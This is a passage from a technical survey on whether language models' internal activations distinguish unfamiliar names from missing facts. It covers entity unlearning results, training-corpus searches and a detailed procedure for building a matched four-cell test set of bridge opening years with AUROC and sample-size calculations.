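Researchers can also try to make a model forget a person it knows. In *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Yamashita, Ito and colleagues (2025) trained a model to respond to a name such as Stephen King as it responds to the name of an invented author. To do this, they used latents for known and unknown entities, which they found with Ferrando and colleagues' method.

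Let zⱼ be the value of latent j on the last token of the name, before the autoencoder sets low values to zero. For each layer, the training minimises

L = Σ max(zⱼ + c, 0) + Σ max(c − zⱼ, 0),

where the first sum covers the known-entity latents, the second covers the unknown-entity latents, and c is 1. The loss reaches zero when every known-entity latent is at or below −1 and every unknown-entity latent is at or above 1. The training input is only the name. It contains no facts about King, so any loss of facts is a side effect of changing how the model responds to his name.

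The researchers applied the method to the model's knowledge of 100 real people and stopped before the model lost much knowledge about anyone else. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The adversarial prompts are designed to get around the unlearning.

| Model | Fill in the blank | Direct question | Adversarial prompt | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 80.7 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
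| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 46.2 | 37.9 | 56.3 | 83.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, before | 84.6 | 77.4 | 78.2 | 83.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B, after | 60.4 | 48.2 | 62.6 | 82.2 |

Changing the response to a name clearly made many facts harder to recall, but it did not remove them all, since both models still answered about half of the questions correctly overall. Before unlearning, Llama did about equally well on direct questions and adversarial prompts. Afterwards, it did 18 points better on the adversarial prompts than on the direct questions, so it had probably kept many facts that direct questions no longer brought out. In Ferrando and colleagues' steering experiments, adding the unknown-entity direction made attention heads that retrieve facts attend less to the name, which suggests how this could happen.

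Yamashita and colleagues argue that their method makes the model actually forget. They took the activations at the last token of a person's name, converted them into the 50 most closely associated vocabulary tokens, and measured what share of those tokens appear in text about that person. Their method greatly reduced this share in the middle and later layers of Llama, while an older method that only suppresses outputs left it almost unchanged.

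That measurement covers 20 people and uses models trained for longer, until they answered no questions about the person correctly or reached 200 rounds. It also examines the same token that the method alters, so a low share there may only mean that the model no longer retrieves facts when it processes the name, while its weights still contain them. Asking about "the author of *Carrie*" without naming King would better test whether the facts are gone.

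### How far invented training data resembles real training

The models trained on invented people had between 7 million and about 3 billion parameters. In the diary study, size changed the results so much that a failure at this scale is weak evidence that larger models would also fail.

Invented biographies are also much more uniform than ordinary text. If almost every biography includes a birthplace but none of Farrowby's do, a model could learn that pattern. Texts about real people follow no fixed list and leave out most facts, so a model that detects Farrowby's missing birthplace might not detect which facts it lacks about a real person.

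Researchers often add invented people to a finished model because training one from scratch is expensive. Zucchet and colleagues found that when they trained a model on new people, its performance on the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies helped only partly. A model may therefore lose facts labelled "known" before the test, and the researcher won't notice without checking them again after the last round of training. Prato and colleagues had a similar problem when they taught the diaries first and the recall task second, so they trained on both together.

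A model may also associate a name with things from its earlier training. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reduces this risk by rejecting invented names that appear in OpenWebText, which it describes as GPT-2's training corpus. OpenWebText is actually a public recreation of that corpus, so a name could pass the filter and still appear in the original.

### Searching the training text of open models

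When a model's training text is public, researchers can search it for real cases like Farrowby's. They can count the passages that mention a person to estimate how familiar the name is to the model, and the passages that mention both the person and the answer to estimate the model's chance to learn the fact. If many passages mention the person but none also mention the answer, the name is probably familiar to the model and the fact is probably missing.

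Mentions of an entity are hard to count with a plain text search. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses passages that call the American football team "the Bills" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labelled mentions of more than seven million entities in English Wikipedia, including indirect mentions. More than 97% of the passages found using these labels were relevant, whereas the share for plain text search fell as low as 27% as it returned more passages.

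They also trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on this text. The models reached only 7.4% accuracy on PopQA overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appear together. The second count therefore tracks what a model learns. It is approximate, because a passage can mention a quarterback and Buffalo without saying where he was born. A fact may also be spread over several passages, or follow from other facts, without the person and the answer appearing together.

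Larger corpora allow similar checks with less detail. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) searched the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models, for samples of real and invented entities. Depending on the type of fact, the median real entity occurred 112 to 1,989 times and the median invented one 0 to 2 times. These counts can confirm that the model saw one group of names more often than the other, but not that it lacks a particular fact about a name it has seen.

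Counts of matching word sequences help only a little in predicting errors. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (2025) tested this with a model trained on RedPajama, another public corpus. On TriviaQA, adding the counts to the model's token probabilities improved a simple classifier's accuracy by one or two percentage points. Many of the sequences of four or more words in the test data never occur verbatim in RedPajama, so finding no match is weak evidence that the model never saw the fact worded differently.

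## How to build a test set that separates the two

The procedure below builds such a test set using only questions about the year a bridge opened. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used similar questions about bridges, museums and universities to estimate how many facts models store. Years work well as answers because a program can grade them and a model can rarely guess them. Li estimates that a founding year has about 500 plausible values, so a model needs about nine bits of information to get it exactly right.

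### Fix the model and the claim

The first step is to choose a model, because what counts as ignorance depends on the model. OLMo 7B is a good choice because its pretraining text, Dolma, is public. The next step is to write down the claim to be tested, such as "After OLMo 7B has processed a question, its activations show whether it lacks the year, independently of how familiar the bridge's name is."

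The right place to record the activations depends on the claim. This claim concerns one fact, so the right place is the last token of the question, not the end of the bridge's name.

The purpose of the test also determines how to train the probe. Researchers can find out what an existing probe responds to by testing it on the new questions without retraining it. To find out whether the activations contain information about what the model knows at all, they need to train a new probe on all four combinations of familiarity and knowledge. If they train it on only the usual two (familiar and known, unfamiliar and unknown), it could learn familiarity instead.

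Researchers should fix the remaining settings before looking at any test results. In his first study of Bielik, Brzezinka clipped extreme activations before calculating how widely activity was spread. When he later tried four cut-offs on the smallest model, the one he had used gave the best AUROC for entropy, 0.944, against 0.890 to 0.910 for the others.

### Estimate exposure to each name

A test builder can take a list of bridges from Wikidata and count how often each name occurs in Dolma. Jung and Gonen did this kind of search with Infini-gram, a tool that finds exact word sequences in very large collections. The builder should leave out names that many bridges share, such as "High Bridge", because their counts combine several bridges. Li dealt with shared names partly by adding a detail to the question, as in "the town of Eliot in York County, Maine". Every question in the set then needs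 such a detail, or its presence will become a cue.

A count shows only that the name was in the text, so the test set also needs a check that the model recognises it. Li and Shi (2026) developed a test for this, called NameRank, in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*. They prompt a model to say what it knows about a name or to reply "unknown", and a second model judges the answer. The answer counts as recognition only if it contains a specific, correct fact that the model could neither guess nor take from the question. Invented people and products scored at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Invented research papers scored 0.06, because their titles revealed some of the content. Bridge names can do the same, so a model should get no credit for saying that the Borden Avenue Bridge carries Borden Avenue.

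Li and Shi chose an open question because a model may recognise something through one fact but fail when asked for another. For bridges, this means judging recognition by facts other than the opening year, so that a bridge can count as recognised even if the model does not know when it opened.

Results from other models can help with a shortlist. Across 36 models, differences between entities explained 56% of the variation in recognition, and differences between models explained 9%. The rest includes noise and cases in which a particular model recognises a particular name unusually well or badly, so the final check has to use OLMo. Asking a model whether it knows a name is a poor shortcut, because Li and Shi found that such self-reports reflect what is common in text generally, not what the model knows.

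### Measure knowledge of each fact

You can write four wordings of the question, such as "In what year did the Manhattan Bridge open?" and "When did the Manhattan Bridge first open to the public?", and sample eight answers to each, the number Calderon and colleagues used. This gives 32 answers per bridge. The year counts as known if more than half of the answers to each wording are right, and as provisionally unknown if none of the 32 is right. You can set the other bridges aside, but you should report how many there were, because leaving them out makes the test easier than real use.

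If the attempts were independent, 32 wrong answers would rule out, with 95% confidence, any chance of success above

1 − 0.05^(1/32) ≈ 0.09

per attempt. With only eight wrong answers, the same limit would be 0.31. Repeated attempts by one model aren't fully independent, so the true limits are looser.

Three further checks make the "unknown" label more reliable. The first is to let the model reason before it answers, which often recovers a fact it can't recall directly. The second is to ask for the year under every common name the bridge has. The third is to offer four years to choose from, because Calderon and colleagues found that models can often pick out an answer they fail to produce. They shuffled the options so that the right one appeared in each position twice over eight attempts. A bridge is dropped from the unknown group if the model picks the right year at least six times out of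 eight. This also removes some bridges whose year the model doesn't know, because a model that guesses the same one of four plausible years every time will be right for a quarter of them.

*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) gives a rough idea of how many mistakes remain. When instructed to be accurate, models correctly answered 0.8% to 3.2% of the questions they had got wrong six times out of six, depending on the model and prompt. The same instruction corrected 9% to 51% of their errors on facts they had earlier got right every time.

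The answer key also needs checking, because some bridges opened in stages or replaced an older bridge of the same name. If two reliable sources give different years for a bridge, it should be left out of the test set.

### Fill all four cells

The table shows one candidate for each combination, all from New York, with the correct year.

| | Year known | Year unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar name** | Brooklyn Bridge (1883) | Manhattan Bridge (1909) |
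| **Unfamiliar name** | Blackwell's Island Bridge (1909) | Borden Avenue Bridge (1908) |

These placements are guesses until OLMo has answered the questions. If it gives the correct opening date for the Manhattan Bridge, that bridge moves to the left.

One way to find familiar names with unknown years is to start with the bridges that Dolma mentions most often and work down, keeping those whose year the model never produces. A small model will fail on many of them. The next step is to search Dolma for passages that contain both the name and the year, to check that the model had little chance to learn the fact.

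To find unfamiliar wordings with known years, one can start with bridges whose years the model gives correctly when asked by their common names, then look for their other names in Wikidata's alias lists, old newspapers and histories. For example, Blackwell's Island Bridge is an early name for the Queensboro Bridge. An alias is usable if it is rare in Dolma, refers to only one bridge and gives no hint of the date. "Salazar Bridge", the original name of Lisbon's 25 de Abril Bridge, fails the last condition because it points to the years of Salazar's rule.

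The next step is to ask all four questions again with the alias. If the model still gives the right year, the item belongs in the lower left cell. If it fails, the item goes in a separate fifth group.

The lower left cell is the hardest to fill. To answer a question about Blackwell's Island Bridge, a model has to connect that name with the Queensboro Bridge, and it will usually have learned the connection from text that contains both names. Rarer aliases leave fewer items that the model can answer. The aliases that remain are less familiar to the model than the common names, but they can't be entirely new to it. Misspellings such as "Brookllyn Bridge" are easier to produce, but they test only whether a detector responds to odd spelling.

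This cell is also harder to interpret because, once a model has connected the alias with the bridge, its activations may resemble those for the common name. A familiarity detector could then correctly leave the question unflagged. The comparison between the two cells in the top row avoids this problem, so it should count the most.

Adding a second question, about the length of the main span, can make the top row stricter. For half the bridges, the model should know the year but not the span, and for the other half, the span but not the year. Every name then appears once with a known answer and once with an unknown one, as in the design that withholds one attribute from each invented person's biography. Neither the name nor the type of question alone predicts the label, so a detector has to use both together.

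### Match the cells and hold out whole groups

Familiarity is a matter of degree, so sorting names into two rows isn't enough. Within the top row, the bridges whose years a model knows will tend to be the most famous. Pairing each of them with a bridge from the same row that has a similar number of mentions, but whose year the model doesn't know, helps control for this difference. If the number of mentions alone still separates the two cells, with an AUROC well away from 0.5, the matching has failed.

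The four cells should also match on the number of tokens in the name, the country, the type of bridge and the decade in which it opened. Each cell should use the same question templates in the same proportions. The Brooklyn Bridge is a poor match for the other three examples because it opened about 25 years earlier. The little-known Carroll Street Bridge in Brooklyn, from 1889, would be a better match for it.

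Token counts have to come from the tokenizer of the model under test. In Brzezinka's first study, token count alone separated the same famous athletes from the same invented ones with an AUROC of 0.681 under one Bielik tokenizer and 0.612 under another. Some items have no good match, and leaving them out is safer than accepting a poor one. Under the first tokenizer, for example, a few large Polish cities had single-token names, and no invented place name was that short.

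The next step is to divide the items into training and test sets by bridge, not by question, so that every name for a bridge and every question about it are in the same set. Otherwise a probe could learn that the Queensboro Bridge goes with a known answer and reuse this for the same bridge under the name Blackwell's Island Bridge, if the two names produce similar activations. The training set should also leave out at least one template and all bridges from one continent, and the probe should be tested separately on that continent's bridges. A further test on museums would show whether the signal is specific to bridges.

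The probe's layer should be chosen without using the test set. Brzezinka checked how much this matters by repeatedly choosing the best layer and activity measure on half of his athletes and scoring that choice on the other half. The average scores were 0.928 to 0.970, compared with 0.946 to 0.984 when he used all the athletes for both steps. The drop could be much larger for a weaker signal.

### Run the baselines and report every pair of cells

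A useful check is to train a question-only baseline on the same training items and test it on the same pairs of cells, as Seo and colleagues did for whole datasets with their Approximate Question-side Effect. In the top row, the baseline's AUROC should be close to 0.5. If it isn't, the next step is to look for the cue and match again. The baseline may well separate familiar names from unfamiliar ones, which is fine as long as the results for each pair are reported separately.

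Four cells make six pairs. Suppose that a detector should give higher scores to questions whose answers are missing. The table shows the AUROC for three imaginary detectors, with equal numbers of items in each cell. The third responds mostly to familiarity: an unfamiliar name raises its score by two standard deviations, and a missing fact raises it by half a standard deviation. If the scores in each cell follow a bell curve, and the average scores of two cells differ by *d* standard deviations, then

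AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

| Cells compared, with the higher score expected first | Familiarity only | Knowledge only | Mostly familiarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unknown, familiar known | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Unfamiliar unknown, unfamiliar known | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Unfamiliar unknown, familiar unknown | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Unfamiliar known, familiar known | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
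| Unfamiliar unknown, familiar known | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Familiar unknown, unfamiliar known | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| All unknown, all known | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The usual test, with famous and invented names, covers only the comparison in the fifth row, where all three detectors do well. The last row alone would also be misleading. One detector ranks a familiar name with a missing fact above an unfamiliar name with a known one only 14% of the time, but its pooled score of 0.60 makes it look like a weak detector of knowledge.

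### How many items each cell needs

An AUROC measured on a few dozen items can be far from the true value. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for its standard error. If A is the true AUROC, with n₁ positive and n₂ negative items, then

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)}.

Q₁ is the chance that two random positive items both score above one random negative item. Q₂ is the chance that one random positive item scores above two random negative ones. Hanley and McNeil approximate them as

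Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

These expressions assume that the scores follow a negative exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil tried other distributions and found that the standard error hardly changed.

With 42 items on each side, as in Brzezinka's first study, and an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The standard error is then

√[(0.16 + 41 × 0.0267 + 41 × 0.0711) / 1,764] ≈ 0.049.

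The 95% interval runs from about 0.70 to 0.90. The standard error at an AUROC of 0.50 is 0.063, so a detector that performs at chance could score 0.60 by luck.

Comparing two detectors takes more items. Let V = Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A², which is 0.135 for an AUROC of 0.70 and 0.098 for 0.80. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference with a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of items on each side is

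n = [(1.645 √(2 × 0.135) + 0.84 √(0.135 + 0.098)) / 0.10]² ≈ 158.

A 90% chance requires 216 items on each side, and a 95% chance requires 271. These figures assume that each detector is tested on a separate sample. If both detectors score the same questions, their errors tend to be correlated, and fewer items are enough. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two AUROC estimates, a similar calculation gives about 80 on each side. The correlation is hard to predict, so 160 items per cell, or 640 in the test set, is a sensible target.

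That number is also enough for the comparison in the top row, where a familiarity detector should score 0.50. Distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.60 from 0.50, with the same one-sided test and 80% chance of success, takes about 100 items per cell. With 42 items per cell, the true AUROC would have to be about 0.65 to give the same chance. All these calculations assume that items are independent, so four questions about one bridge should be counted as roughly one item.

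### What the method costs

Labelling is most of the work. If one rare alias in ten qualifies, getting 160 test items for the hardest cell requires 1,600 aliases. With 32 answers to each, that makes 51,200 answers. The training set needs its own items too.

Matching also makes the questions less typical. The most famous bridges are excluded because no equally famous bridge has an unknown year, and rare aliases become a quarter of the test. The scores therefore don't predict how well a detector will do for ordinary users. If only 10% of the unknown answers in real use concerned familiar names, and only 10% of the known ones concerned unfamiliar names, the detector in the last column of the table would score about 0.90, compared with 0.60 on the balanced set. We can use the balanced set to find out what a detector responds to, but we need a natural sample of questions to measure how useful it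 is.

The labels also apply to only one model, so anyone who reuses the bridges with another model has to repeat the labelling and matching. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues likewise recommend building a separate dataset for each model.

A fixed list shared by all models would take less work, but the filters that make a list portable can remove the most useful items. Li drops a question if a stronger model gets it wrong and a weaker one gets it right, because such questions are often ambiguous. That makes sense for estimating a model's size, but in a test of self-knowledge it would discard facts that one model happens to lack even though they are easy enough for others.

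A published test set also goes out of date. Once the questions and answers are online, later models may train on them and learn a year that earlier models did not know. A list that puts "Blackwell's Island Bridge" next to "Queensboro Bridge" makes the alias more familiar, and an invented name stops being new once enough copies of the list circulate. This is why Jung and Gonen plan to release the program that generates their invented concepts as well as the concepts themselves. For bridges, researchers could publish the program and a small sample, keep the main test set private, and record the date they labelled each item.

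### Choosing a test by its use

Many applications don't need a detector that separates missing knowledge from unfamiliarity. A chatbot that only has to catch invented drug names can be tested on a mix of real and invented names, as long as the invented ones look realistic and the real ones include rare drugs.

Deciding when to look something up is another case where familiarity may be good enough. If the chatbot looks up an unfamiliar bridge whose opening year it already knew, it loses a little time but can still give the right answer. Looking up is worthwhile when

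(chance of a wrong answer) × (cost of a wrong answer) > (cost of looking up).

If a wrong answer is 20 times as bad as a search, the chatbot should search whenever its chance of being wrong is above 5%.

In his later study, Brzezinka tested whether a familiarity probe could make such decisions. He ranked questions about Polish entities by the probe's score and calculated a model's error rate as it answered more of them, starting with the most familiar. Averaged over these stages, Bielik 11B's error rate was 70.1%, compared with 84.1% if it answered everything. Semantic entropy did only slightly better, at 69.7%, but it needs five answers and a second model to group them, while the probe can be used before the model generates any text. Across the three models that never refused to answer, the error rate averaged 82.5% with the probe and 81.7% with semantic entropy.

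With error rates this high, looking up every answer would be better than either method. A probe is more useful when the model answers most questions correctly and searching is slow or expensive. Its scores also need converting into chances of error. Brzezinka trained the probe to separate real names from invented ones, and when he read its scores as chances of a wrong answer, they were off by 0.41 to 0.64 on average. A simple adjustment based on graded answers reduced this to 0.063 or less. But when nearly every answer is wrong, predicting the same high chance of error for every question would be just as accurate.

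A familiarity detector is a poor choice if users mostly ask for details about well-known subjects, such as the year the Manhattan Bridge opened. The top-row score is the relevant one for that use, because the names in that row are equally familiar and only the model's knowledge differs.
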